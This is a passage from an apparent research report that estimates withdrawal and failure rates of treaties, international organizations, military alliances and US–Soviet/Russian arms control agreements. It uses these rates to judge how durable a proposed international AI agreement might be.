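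Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations* (2023), went back to the UN's register and arrived at a much lower figure. His data cover 2,579 treaties from 1945 to 2010 and contain 1,430 withdrawals of all kinds, close to Helfer's total. However, he classifies only 572 of them as unilateral, meaning that one state left while the others remained bound. The other 858, or 60%, were cooperative in some way:

- All the members ended the treaty together, as the members of the Warsaw Pact did in 1991.
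- A new treaty replaced the old one. A state that ratifies the International Labour Organization's 1973 convention on the minimum working age automatically leaves nine older conventions.
- A state handed its obligations to a larger body. Greece left several economic agreements when it joined the European Economic Community in 1981, because the Community already belonged to them.
- A state ceased to exist, as East Germany did in 1990.

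Helfer makes no such distinction in his total, so a government that tightened its rules on child labour could add nine exits to it. Schmidt's definition is clearly better for estimating a failure rate, but it still includes some trivial cases, which Helfer calls "housekeeping" denunciations. In 2003, for example, Australia's foreign ministry proposed leaving three labour conventions that it said no longer served any purpose. Such an exit counts as unilateral if one state leaves while others stay, and Schmidt acknowledges that his data include politically insignificant exits.

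The definition of exit explains less than half of the gap between the two rates. Schmidt counts 74,255 ratifications, more than twice as many as Helfer, although his period is only six years longer. Much of the difference is probably because he includes accessions, successions and other ways of becoming a party. Assuming 25 years at risk per ratification, as for Helfer, gives about 1.86 million membership-years. The yearly rate is then 0.08% for all 1,430 withdrawals and 0.03% for the 572 unilateral ones. The unilateral rate is about a sixth of Helfer's. Counting only unilateral withdrawals cuts the rate by a factor of 2.5, and almost all of the remaining gap comes from Schmidt's larger number of membership-years.

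Gaps in the register affect both counts. Schmidt found that about half of its multilateral treaty records (3,871 of 7,796) do not show which states joined or left. The 2,579 treaties in his data all have at least one recorded ratification, and states had withdrawn from 349 of them (13.5%), counting all routes of withdrawal. Helfer's 3.5% may be so much lower because the register could not have shown an exit for many of his 5,416 treaties.

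The register also over-represents states that leave by the rules. In the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty unilaterally, only two states broke the treaty's notice requirement. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees, and China gave none instead of six months when it left the International Rice Commission. Schmidt suspects that exits that break the rules are less likely to be registered. The register omits states that stop complying without formally leaving.

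### Security treaties and the price of leaving

Restraint regimes are mostly security treaties, which states seldom leave. Schmidt's data contain 244 security treaties but only nine first exits from them, or 3.7 per 100 treaties, compared with 8.6 per 100 for treaties of all kinds. At the overall rate, there would have been about 21 exits. Nine is a small number, but the shortfall is too large to be explained by chance alone.

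This is not very reassuring. The data end in 2010, before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory. More importantly, both Helfer and Schmidt leave out bilateral treaties, which made up much of American and Soviet arms control. Helfer notes that exits from bilateral treaties are far more numerous, although the records are less complete. He excluded them partly because one party's exit ends the whole treaty. An AI agreement that depends on the United States and China would be vulnerable to this kind of exit, and we can't estimate its rate from either dataset.

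A state that leaves a treaty loses some later cooperation from the remaining members, which may help to explain why leaving is rare. Schmidt measured this loss by counting how many treaties the remaining members ratified that the departing state already belonged to, before and after the exit, and comparing them with similar non-members. In the seven years after an exit, the members ratified 7.9% fewer of these treaties than the comparison would predict. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that is about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. The non-members did not change their behaviour, so he concludes that leaving damages a state's relationships with the members rather than its general reputation. When the treaty concerned security or economics, the members also ratified fewer of the departing state's treaties on other subjects.

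An 8% reduction in future ratifications matters to a government that is tired of a fisheries body, but it is unlikely to stop a government from withdrawing when it believes its security is at stake. France announced its intentions well before it withdrew from NATO's agreement on stationing troops in 1966, and it went ahead despite its allies' anger.

### Exits from international organizations

The third count covers organizations rather than treaties. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses a dataset compiled mainly from news reports, because organizations do not report membership changes to any central register. It covers 534 formal organizations, each with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states, and records 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. In 101 of these, the organization suspended a member, usually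 after a coup or another retreat from democracy. The other 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year worldwide. In an article for Good Authority, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that 127 countries had withdrawn from at least one organization and that 90 of the organizations had lost a member through withdrawal.

The article also reports that withdrawals occurred in 2% of country-years. It would be easy to read this as a 2% yearly chance that a member leaves, but a country-year is one state in one year, however many organizations it belongs to. The United States belongs to about 90, so each year it has about 90 opportunities to leave something. If a state has m memberships, each with the same hazard h, its chance of leaving at least one in a year is

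1 − (1 − h)^m

If a state with m memberships has a 2% chance of leaving at least one organization in a given year, the yearly chance of leaving any particular one is about 0.02/m. That is about 0.02% for a state with 90 memberships, 0.05% for one with 40, and 0.1% for one with 20. The true figure is a little higher, because a year in which a state leaves three organizations counts only once. At 0.05% a year, a membership has a 98% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 36% at 2% a year.

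The exposure figures in the table are based on assumptions of 25 years at risk per ratification and 40 memberships per state, so only the rough size of each rate is reliable.

| Count | Period | Exits | Basis of the conversion | Rate per membership-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helfer, all exits from treaties | 1945–2004 | 1,547 | 0.80 million membership-years | 0.19% |
| Schmidt, all exits from treaties | 1945–2010 | 1,430 | 1.86 million membership-years | 0.08% |
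| Schmidt, unilateral exits only | 1945–2010 | 572 | 1.86 million membership-years | 0.03% |
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, withdrawals from organizations | 1914–2022 | 387 | 2% of country-years, 40 memberships per state | 0.05% |

### Which states leave, and when

In the data that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected, states are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have moved away from those of the other members, and when their power is declining relative to others. They explain the second finding by arguing that withdrawal is usually a bargaining move. In about two thirds of withdrawals, the state is trying to change the organization, and a declining state has a reason to press for change now because it expects to have less leverage later. Bargaining would also explain why states carry out only about one in ten threats to leave. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened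 to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and then stayed.

Governments led by populists complain more about international organizations but do not leave them at a higher rate. States are also no more likely to leave organizations with greater authority, or to leave as their economies become more integrated with the rest of the world. All three factors are popular explanations for withdrawal.

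The International Whaling Commission is the case most relevant to restraint. Canada left in 1982, the year the commission agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling. Iceland left in 1992, and Japan left in 2018 after many failed attempts at negotiation. These departures do not seem to have caused one another. Several governments appear to have objected to the same change of policy and left at different times. The case suggests that the risk of exit depends on how much an agreement demands, and that it can jump when the demands increase. An average over a body's quiet decades would miss this. The case also shows that a dissatisfied state may stay for a long time, as Japan did for 36 years after the moratorium vote.

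Departures sometimes spread, particularly after a powerful member leaves. Britain withdrew from the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight other states had followed by 2017. But the study finds that most exits are isolated, and that clusters more often consist of one government leaving several bodies. Canada, for example, left three after an austerity budget in the early 2010s. Withdrawals average three or four a year, but the largest peaks came at times of geopolitical upheaval. The Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization in the late 1930s, and the Soviet Union and its allies left several global bodies around 1950.

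The number of withdrawals did not rise in the years up to 2022, despite the publicity around Brexit and the first Trump administration. Relative to the growing number of organizations and members, it fell.

### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international bodies. Only six of them meet the dataset's definition of a formal organization, among them the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Many of the others are funds, forums or parts of the UN. Two of them, the UN University and a board of UN agency heads, have no member states.

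Even six is a lot by past standards. According to Good Authority, the United States had previously withdrawn from 18 organizations in its history, and never from more than two in one year. Those exits must have taken place in at least nine years, or at least 8% of the years since 1914, compared with 2% for all countries. Part of this difference reflects how many organizations the United States belongs to. If it had belonged to 90 throughout those 112 years, 18 exits would be about 0.18% per membership-year. Its real rate was probably higher, because it belonged to fewer organizations in the early decades. An AI agreement would depend on the United States far more than on the average state, so the American rate is more useful than the rate for all countries.

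The American total also depends heavily on the definition of withdrawal. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) counts 115 American withdrawals from multilateral institutions between 1945 and 2020. The count includes decisions to stop funding a body while remaining a member, as the Obama administration did with UNESCO in 2011, and decisions to abandon agreements that the United States had signed but never ratified, such as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Few of these decisions would count as exits in the other datasets, but they may matter as much as formal exits for a restraint regime.

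Few of the recent withdrawals are known to have taken effect. The United States has left the World Health Organization, and its exit from UNESCO, announced in 2025, takes effect on 31 December 2026. The six withdrawals on the January list are less certain, because most organizations impose a waiting period of six months to a year and a government can cancel its notice before the period ends. Notices sent in January 2026 would take effect between July 2026 and January 2027. In March 2026 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas still described all six as announcements. A dataset should list them as pending until each organization confirms a date.

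If all six exits go through, they should count as six events in the average rate at which memberships end. They should count as one event in estimating how often governments turn against their commitments, because they have a common origin and so are not independent. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that in February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organization to which the United States belonged, with a recommendation on whether to leave.

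The two answers can be combined by multiplying the chance that a government begins such a purge in a given year by the chance that a particular agreement is on its list. One purge in 112 years gives a yearly chance of 1.3%, using the estimate that adds half an event. Six organizations out of 90 gives a 7% chance of being listed. The product adds about 0.09% a year to the risk facing an ordinary American membership.

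The 7% is the part least likely to carry over to an AI agreement, which would not be an ordinary membership. The January list left out the UN as a whole, NATO and the World Bank, where the United States has the most influence, and mostly named smaller bodies that it could leave with little to lose. An AI agreement might be as safe as those three if it gave the United States a strong advantage over its rivals, but could be among the first to be listed if it mainly held back American companies. If its chance of being listed were 50%, purges alone would add about 0.7% a year to the risk of withdrawal, several times the rate at which the United States has left organizations in the past.

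## How often whole agreements end

An agreement may carry on after a member leaves, so the exit rates in the previous section are not failure rates. The link between the two depends on which members the agreement can afford to lose. The previous section's formula for a state with many memberships also gives the chance that at least one of n parties leaves in a given year, if each has the same chance h and they decide independently:

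1 − (1 − h)^n

At h = 0.2%, about the highest of the rates per membership-year, a treaty with 190 members has a 32% chance of losing at least one of them in a year. If any single exit would end the treaty, it has almost no chance of lasting 50 years. If only two members are pivotal, the chance that either leaves in a year is 0.4%, and the treaty has an 82% chance of lasting 50 years.

An average withdrawal rate fits few treaties. At 0.2% per member per year, the NPT would lose a member every two or three years, but only North Korea has claimed to have left since the treaty took effect in 1970.

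### Contagion

The formula's larger weakness is that it assumes states decide independently. Scher and colleagues worry that if one country withdrew from their proposed AI agreement so that it could race towards superintelligence, others might follow. Their draft therefore requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must help certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves.

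If exits from the 190-member treaty always came in groups of four, the average rate per member would still be 0.2%, or 0.38 exits a year, but they would arrive as roughly one group every ten years. The chance of any exit in a given year would fall from 32% to 9%, while the chance of losing at least four members would rise from 0.06% to 9%. The formula therefore overstates how often such a treaty loses any members and greatly understates how often it loses several at once.

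Contagion can also lead a pivotal party to leave. The other 188 members produce about 0.38 exits a year. If each exit had a 1% chance of prompting one of the two great powers to leave, the yearly failure rate would roughly double, from 0.4% to 0.8%. If the chance were 5%, the rate would be about 2.3%. This chance is hard to measure, but even a small one could add more to the failure rate than the pivotal parties' own exit rate does.

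*The resilience of the multirelational structure of geopolitical treaties* (2022) models the world's treaties as a network and simulates the effects of unilateral withdrawals. It argues that nobody can rule out a disruptive cascade that starts with a minor agreement or a second-tier country. But the simulation doesn't measure how often cascades happen, which would require a record of what followed actual withdrawals.

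### What happens to organizations that lose members

The best such record comes from *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), which followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014. It counted an organization as dead when it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat, but not when another body replaced or absorbed it. 136 organizations died, a rate of 0.7% per organization-year. At that rate, an organization would have a 70% chance of lasting 50 years.

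Only 7% of the organizations that died had ever lost a member through withdrawal, and about 13% of withdrawals were followed by the organization's death at any later date. Even a perfect forecast of withdrawals would therefore miss most deaths.

The main analysis uses Cox models to compare organizations in the year after a withdrawal with similar organizations that had not just lost a member. On average, withdrawals had no statistically significant effect on an organization's risk of death, and neither did the number or share of members that left. The authors had expected this, because the remaining members may find it easier to agree once a dissenter has gone, and a painful exit can deter others from leaving. After Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, for instance, popular support for integration rose in other EU countries.

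However, the estimates are too imprecise to show that withdrawals are harmless. The point estimate is that a withdrawal by any member raises an organization's risk of death by 58%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 61% decrease to a more than sixfold increase. Withdrawals affected only 252 organization-years, in which about two deaths would be expected at the ordinary rate. If that rate is 0.7% a year, the top of the interval is a risk of about 4% in the year after a withdrawal. The data are compatible with no contagion, and also with enough contagion to account for most of the failure rate in the example above.

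*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier version of the study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, found that an organization's risk of death was about three times as high when a third of its members left. For the published version, they lagged the withdrawals by a year and removed two small organizations, and the result was no longer statistically significant. One of the organizations removed was CENTO, a Cold War alliance that collapsed in 1979 when Turkey, Pakistan and Iran, three quarters of its members, announced they were leaving. The other, the G3, fell below three members when Venezuela left in 2006.

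Excluding these small bodies was reasonable because a member's withdrawal also ends the organization, so the cases can't show whether one event causes the other. But an AI agreement that depends on two great powers would also end if either withdrew. The finding that organizations usually survive withdrawals applies to bodies that can continue without a member, and the study left out the clearest cases of bodies that could not.

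The two results on exits by important members are opposite. In one, an agreement was about five times as likely to end in the year after a founding member withdrew, with the risk rising from 0.7% to roughly 4%. The interval is wide, from 1.4 to 20 times. The data include only 74 founder withdrawals, so the result probably depends on two or three agreements that ended. The withdrawals did not necessarily cause those endings. For example, founding members left the Warsaw Pact shortly before it dissolved, but the end of the Cold War explains both events.

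For economically powerful states the sign was reversed, with a coefficient of −37, which implies that their departure reduces the risk of death to practically zero. The paper suggests that a powerful state's exit can force reforms or unite the remaining members. The UN Industrial Development Organization, for example, lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996, but it cut its staff and survived.

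A simpler explanation for so extreme a coefficient is that no organization in the sample died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit. The data contain about 100 such announcements. At a death rate of 0.7% a year, one would expect fewer than one death among them and about an even chance of seeing none, so the absence of deaths is very weak evidence of a protective effect. The authors also found that organizations were safer when the departing state later returned, but a state can only return to an organization that still exists.

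Five of the 51 organizations that lost a powerful member eventually ended. Three of the five were commodity bodies, the closest thing in this dataset to restraint regimes, because many of them tried to support prices by limiting supply. The International Bauxite Association ended in 1997, six years after Australia, which mined about 30% of the world's bauxite, announced it would leave. A group that limits supply struggles to support prices when a large producer is free to sell as much as it likes. An AI agreement would have the same problem if a country with advanced chips and laboratories left.

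### How long American agreements last

Organizations have staff and buildings that help to keep them alive. Most agreements have neither, and the largest study of how long they last covers those of a single country. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, used *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of the agreements that bind the United States. He followed 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 and recorded one as ended when it dropped off the list. This gave 129,518 yearly observations, and 20% of the agreements went out of force. That is about 1,590 endings, so the average yearly rate is

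1,590 / 129,518 ≈ 1.2%

His purpose was to compare two legal forms. A treaty, in American law, needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Presidents make most agreements in another way, as executive agreements, which Congress can authorize by ordinary majorities. Many lawyers regard the two forms as interchangeable. Nyarko found that an executive agreement concluded in 1982 had a 50% chance of ending by 2012, compared with 15% for a comparable treaty. If the hazard was constant over the 30 years, it was 2.3% a year for the executive agreement and 0.5% for the treaty:

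1 − 0.50^(1/30) ≈ 2.3%

1 − 0.85^(1/30) ≈ 0.5%

These three rates fit together poorly. Executive agreements far outnumber treaties, so the average ought to be close to 2.3%, but it is 1.2%, about half that. The risk may have been higher for older agreements, as most agreements in the data were signed after 1982 and had less than 30 years in which to end. The 50% and 15% may also describe only one type of agreement and not the whole list. The 1.2% is a plain count and is the safer figure for agreements in general.

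The 1.2% includes agreements that expired on schedule or were replaced by new ones, as well as those from which a party withdrew. Nyarko counts all of these as breakdowns. START I, the treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, expired at the end of its term in December 2009, but it is counted the same way as if one side had repudiated it.

Nyarko has a reasonable defence for measuring duration instead of compliance. Duration means the same thing for every subject, whereas nobody can say how a breach of a tax treaty ranks against a breach of an arms treaty. Parties also choose the length of a term, and those that doubt they will still want an agreement in ten years can choose a short one, so early expiry may be a sign of weak commitment. But uncertainty is also a reason to choose a short term, as Koremenos has argued, and a government can be uncertain about the future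 while fully intending to keep its word. The 1.2% figure is too high, by an unknown amount, as an estimate of how often states abandon their commitments. It is a better estimate of how often a particular text stops being in force.

It is also unclear whether the treaty form makes agreements last. Senate approval is hard to obtain, so a president may seek it mainly for agreements that he expects the country to keep. In that case, the form reflects existing commitment, and sending a doubtful agreement to the Senate would not make it more durable. The law gives little reason to think that the form itself adds durability. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway argues that a president acting alone can usually withdraw from a treaty more easily than from an agreement that Congress has passed into law. She also argues that the choice between the forms follows historical habit and has no identifiable rational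 basis. If so, the choice is weaker evidence of commitment, but presidents may still have habitually used treaties for more stable subjects. Nyarko's comparison cannot adjust for a government's private intentions because they do not appear in his data.

### Separating the ways of ending

Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun avoided the problem of mixed endings by recording how each agreement ended as well as when. In *Premature Alliance Termination* (2006), which they published in revised form as *Terminating Alliances*, they studied 304 bilateral military alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 and followed them to the end of 2001. An alliance could end in four ways:

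- It could reach its scheduled end (fulfilment).
- A member could lose its independence to an outside power.
- A member could break a major provision or abandon the alliance early. They call this violation, although it includes early exits that this reference would class as withdrawals.
- The members could agree to replace their main obligations with different ones (renegotiation).

They analysed these endings with a competing-risks model, a form of survival analysis in which each case faces several possible causes of failure and ends when the first one occurs. Each cause has its own Cox model, which treats endings from the other causes as censored. This extends the separate counts for exit, expiry and violation described earlier by letting each risk depend on the features of the case.

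The method assumes that the risks are independent once the model accounts for those features, which may not be true here. If allies renegotiate mainly when one of them is about to walk out, renegotiation removes the most fragile alliances from observation, and the measured risk of violation is lower than it would be if nobody could renegotiate. Leeds and Savun thought that renegotiation might substitute for violation in this way, but found that most of the conditions that predicted violation predicted renegotiation poorly.

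They did not publish yearly rates, but their figures allow an estimate. The statistical models cover 3,878 alliance-years.

| How the alliance ended | Alliances | Rate per alliance-year |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 105 | 2.7% |
| Renegotiation | 75 | 1.9% |
| Fulfilment | 47 | 1.2% |
| Loss of independence | 33 | 0.9% |
| All endings | 260 | 6.7% |

The other 44 alliances were censored. Of these, 27 were still in force in 2001, and new alliances with the same main obligations had replaced the other 17. The rates are slightly too high because the alliance-years come from only 289 of the 304 alliances.

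For a restraint agreement without an end date, the rate of violation matters most, but renegotiation also matters when it weakens the obligations. Of the 75 renegotiations, 39 did so. Adding these to the 105 violations gives 144 failures, or 3.7% a year. At that rate, an agreement has a 15% chance of lasting 50 years. If only violations are counted, the rate is 2.7% a year and the chance is 25%.

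When every kind of ending is counted, these alliances ended more than five times as often as Nyarko's agreements. Much of the difference must come from the subject matter, since an alliance asks a state to risk war and many American agreements cover routine administration. The alliance record also spans two world wars, unlike the record of his agreements. The alliance endings can be used to estimate roughly how much his definition matters. Violations and weakened terms make up 55% of them, and if the same share applied to his agreements, about 0.7 percentage points of their 1.2% rate would be genuine failures. The true share is probably lower, because routine agreements face less opposition.

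Alliances are an imperfect model for restraint in another way. Leeds and Savun excluded pacts that promised only non-aggression, in which states simply agree to hold back. They reasoned that such pacts require no active coordination.

### What made alliances fail

In the separate models, some conditions affected only one kind of ending. The percentages in the table are changes in the yearly risk, with the other conditions held constant. A dash means the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

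| Condition | Risk of violation | Risk of renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| A member's share of world power has changed by more than 10% since signing | +154% | – |
| A member's political institutions have changed | +76% | – |
| The outside threat to a member has fallen by more than 30% | – | +67% |
| A member forms a new alliance with an outsider | +119% | +520% |
| Each democratic member | −55% | – |
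| One major power and one minor power | −59% | −46% |
| The agreement also covers non-military matters | −62% | – |
| The agreement required ratification | – | −60% |
| The agreement has a specific term | – | +168% |
| Each step up in required peacetime military coordination | +102% | – |

The figures for outside threat and ratification are weaker than the rest because they are significant only at the 10% level. The effect of new alliances is probably overstated, because some states look for a new ally after deciding to drop the old one.

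Leeds and Savun argue that states sign alliances when the benefits exceed the costs, and that alliances are at risk when conditions change after signing. The result on power supports this argument, and it is a problem for any agreement meant to last for decades because a 10% change is small. China's share of world power, for example, could easily change that much within ten years, and the measured risk of violation would then be two and a half times as high. An agreement between the United States and China would also lack the advantage of alliances between a major and a minor power, in which the weaker side often trades support on other issues for protection.

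The effect of military coordination surprised the authors, who had expected joint commands and shared bases to keep allies together. They tentatively suggest that demanding provisions give allies more to quarrel about. Syria and Libya, for example, agreed on complete military integration in 1980 and soon fell out over how to carry it out. Inspections in an AI treaty might create similar disputes, but they might also prevent violations that would otherwise go unnoticed, and we can't tell from the alliance data which effect would be larger.

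Nyarko's figures imply that the hazard for a treaty is about a quarter of that for an executive agreement. The alliance data complicate this result, because they show no detectable effect of ratification on violation. The 95% interval runs from a 57% reduction to a 48% increase, which excludes a reduction as large as his. Ratified alliances were less likely to end in renegotiation, however. Part of the durability that Nyarko found may therefore come from treaties being harder to revise, and that part would be little evidence of whether states will keep them.

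Proposals for AI agreements differ on whether to set an end date. Scher and colleagues chose an unlimited duration. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a fixed term, followed by a conference that votes on an extension, may be a simple solution with good precedent. The alliance record partly supports this suggestion, since alliances with a fixed term were no more likely to end in violation than those without one. But they were far more likely to end in renegotiation, and about half of all renegotiations in the data weakened the allies' obligations. A fixed-term agreement could also simply expire, as 47 of the 304 alliances did.

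## The record of arms control agreements

Arms control agreements are closer to a halt on AI development than alliances or trade bodies are, because they limit something that could give states a military advantage. The record is small. The treaties that limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear forces failed at a rate of about 2% to 6% a year, depending on which endings count as failures. For multilateral weapons bans, the chance that a given member leaves is only about 0.02% a year, but in one ban it may have been as high as 3% for the members with the strongest reasons to leave.

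### The Uppsala database

AMC Data, a public database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, is one of the most comprehensive lists of arms control agreements. According to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, it covers agreements since 1817, when Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes. The centre released the database in June 2024 and extended it in June 2025, and it now holds 128 agreements. Its linked datasets describe each agreement, the weapons and facilities it covers, its connections to other agreements, how compliance is checked, and which states have signed, ratified or joined.

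The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page charts the cumulative number of treaty withdrawals. An analyst would have to convert this to a rate per membership-year, because a cumulative count can never fall, and growth in the number of memberships would have made it rise faster even if each member's chance of leaving had stayed the same. The analyst would also have to check the membership figures. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) used the database to study states that sign treaties without ratifying them. They found 33 such states listed for the Arms Trade Treaty, but note that UN records now show 25.

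*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. It came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with the data. The sprint's results are short web posts and should be read as early work. At the top level of oversight, an independent body can check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves without a check, and at the third they can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% of the agreements are at the bottom level, which has no oversight. The team also found that states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

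Other results from the same sprint suggest that "independent" is too strong a word. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 of the agreements. The parties themselves ran 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements. For example, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases without a neutral body. Even in multilateral agreements, the parties ran 53% of the mechanisms. International bodies ran only 21% of all mechanisms, but they carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections, which take place when someone suspects cheating.

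The finding of no new verified agreements in the 2000s also depends on how agreements are coded. In 2006, five states signed a treaty making Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which requires members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The 40% figure may be too high for a similar reason, since some agreements rely on another treaty's inspections. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the 31 agreements on six features, such as how much access inspectors have. Users can change the rankings by changing the weight of each feature, so the scores are partly a matter of opinion.

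The sprint's more reliable finding is that 31 of 128 arms control agreements have a verification mechanism. If about three quarters have none, violations of most agreements in the record would be hard to see.

### Studies of success and longevity

Lippert (2025) studied which kinds of arms control agreement do well in a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*. The thesis lists 29 agreements since the First World War that limited non-nuclear forces in Europe. Ten are in force, 16 are no longer valid, one was replaced, one is suspended and one never took effect.

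He also compared 22 European agreements using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that go with a given outcome. He scored each agreement's success from 0 to 1, taking into account how long it lasted, whether it still operates, and whether its parties went to war and, if so, why. Thirteen were full successes, four were failures and five fell in between.

Agreements that capped a country's total forces did worst. Three of the nine agreements with such caps were full successes, compared with ten of the 13 without them. Four of the nine involved great-power rivalry and had neither an outside body to run them nor a demilitarized area. All four fell short, including the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Agreements to keep forces out of a particular place, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic, did much better. A country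 can give up a place more easily than a share of its army, and a rival can more easily see whether troops are there.

The comparison has limits. The ceasefire agreements for Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine have identical features in the data, but he scored the first two as successes and the third as a complete failure. Four of the 13 successes also no longer operate, including the arms limits that followed the Second World War, which ended after serving their purpose. An analyst who counted endings would treat all four as failures unless the count excluded agreements that had been replaced or were no longer needed.

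Budlong's master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), applied the same method to how long agreements last. It covers 29 agreements that have taken effect since 1945, and counts an agreement as long-lived if it lasted more than 24 years. Long life was associated with having at least one nuclear-armed member, and also with having either a body to settle disputes or no verification. Budlong presents the result on verification as a question for further research. It fits the suspicion that undemanding agreements last longest, but the coding makes it weak evidence.

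None of the seven agreements that did not fit the pattern had existed long enough to pass the 24-year mark. Coding them as short counts agreements still in force as failures, the mistake that censoring is meant to prevent. Budlong also counts an agreement as still in force if a later one replaced it, so the 1972 freeze on missile launchers is coded as long despite its five-year term. The two missile treaties that the United States abandoned are also coded as long, because each had lasted about 30 years by then. Budlong suggests that future research use a hazard model, which would correct the treatment of agreements still in force, but researchers would still have to decide which endings count as failures.

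### Six treaties between Washington and Moscow

Six treaties limited American and Soviet or Russian nuclear missiles or the defences against them. All six have ended, so a reader can check the whole record.

| Treaty | What it limited | Took effect | Ended | Years | Manner of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Missile defences | 3 Oct 1972 | 13 June 2002 | 29.7 | The United States withdrew |
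| SALT I Interim Agreement | Launchers for long-range missiles | 3 Oct 1972 | 3 Oct 1977 | 5.0 | Expired, though both sides said they would keep to it |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 1 June 1988 | 2 Aug 2019 | 31.2 | The United States withdrew |
| START I | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | 5 Dec 1994 | 5 Dec 2009 | 15.0 | Expired, with a successor 14 months later |
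| SORT | Deployed long-range warheads | 1 June 2003 | 5 Feb 2011 | 7.7 | New START replaced it |
| New START | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | 5 Feb 2011 | 5 Feb 2026 | 15.0 | Expired without a successor |

The six agreements total about 104 agreement-years. The next table gives their failure rates under several definitions of failure. The raw rate is the number of failures divided by agreement-years, and the Jeffreys estimate adds half a failure to the count before dividing.

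| What counts as failure | Failures | Agreement-years | Raw yearly rate | Jeffreys estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party withdraws | 2 | 104 | 1.9% | 2.4% | 0.4–6.2% |
| The same, plus New START's expiry | 3 | 104 | 2.9% | 3.4% | 0.8–7.7% |
| The same, plus SALT I's expiry | 4 | 104 | 3.9% | 4.3% | 1.3–9.2% |
| One side publicly reports a serious breach | 3 | 77 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 1.1–10.5% |
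| The treaty ends for any reason | 6 | 104 | 5.8% | 6.3% | 2.4–12% |

The estimate nearly triples between the top and bottom rows, although both use the same history. The raw rate of 5.8% is one divided by the treaties' average life of about 17 years. This calculation usually overstates the failure rate, but it works here because all six treaties have ended.

For an agreement with no end date, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, withdrawal is the most relevant of these failures, and its estimated rate is 2.4% a year. If the restraint needs to continue, expiries that left nothing in force also count as failures. New START and SALT I both expired this way. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign SALT II until 1979, and the United States never ratified it. However, both governments said they would keep observing SALT I's limits, so restraint continued informally. The estimate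 is 3.4% if SALT I is excluded for that reason and 4.3% if it is counted.

The fourth row covers three breaches. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet government admitted six years later had violated the ABM Treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, which Russia denied. In January 2023 the United States reported that Russia was refusing New START inspections. The row counts each treaty as failing when the accusation became public, so it has fewer years of exposure. However, the ABM Treaty continued to limit missile defences for 19 years after the radar was discovered, so this rule counts some breaches that the agreement survived.

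The exact dates matter much less than the definition. Counting New START as having failed when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, instead of when it expired, would raise the estimate in the second row only from 3.4% to 3.5%. Dating SORT to 2002, when the two presidents signed it, as Budlong does, would change the results even less.

The United States made both withdrawals, and it left these treaties at more than ten times the rate at which it has left international organizations. The difference is not surprising, because a missile treaty constrains a government far more than membership of a commodity study group does, but it shows that withdrawal rates for ordinary memberships are a poor guide to arms control.

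The six treaties also overlapped, so the 104 agreement-years come from only 53 calendar years of one relationship. At least one of the treaties was in force at all times from October 1972 to February 2026. Counting them as a single regime gives one ending in 53 years, for an estimate of 2.8% a year. If only binding limits on long-range offensive weapons count, there were two periods of restraint with a 17-year gap between them. They lasted 36 years in total and both ended in a lapse, so the estimate is 6.9% a year.

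Adding other agreements between the same countries lowers the rate. Two treaties that limit the size of underground nuclear explosions took effect in December 1990 and are still in force. They add about 70 agreement-years and no withdrawals, which cuts the 2.4% estimate to 1.4%. Neither government has carried out a nuclear test explosion since the early 1990s, so the treaties have barely constrained them. Adding the Great Lakes agreement to the original six instead would reduce the estimate to 0.8%, because it has lasted about 209 years, twice as long as the six treaties put together. But Britain and the United States stopped being rivals long ago, so most of those years are weak evidence about restraint between rivals.

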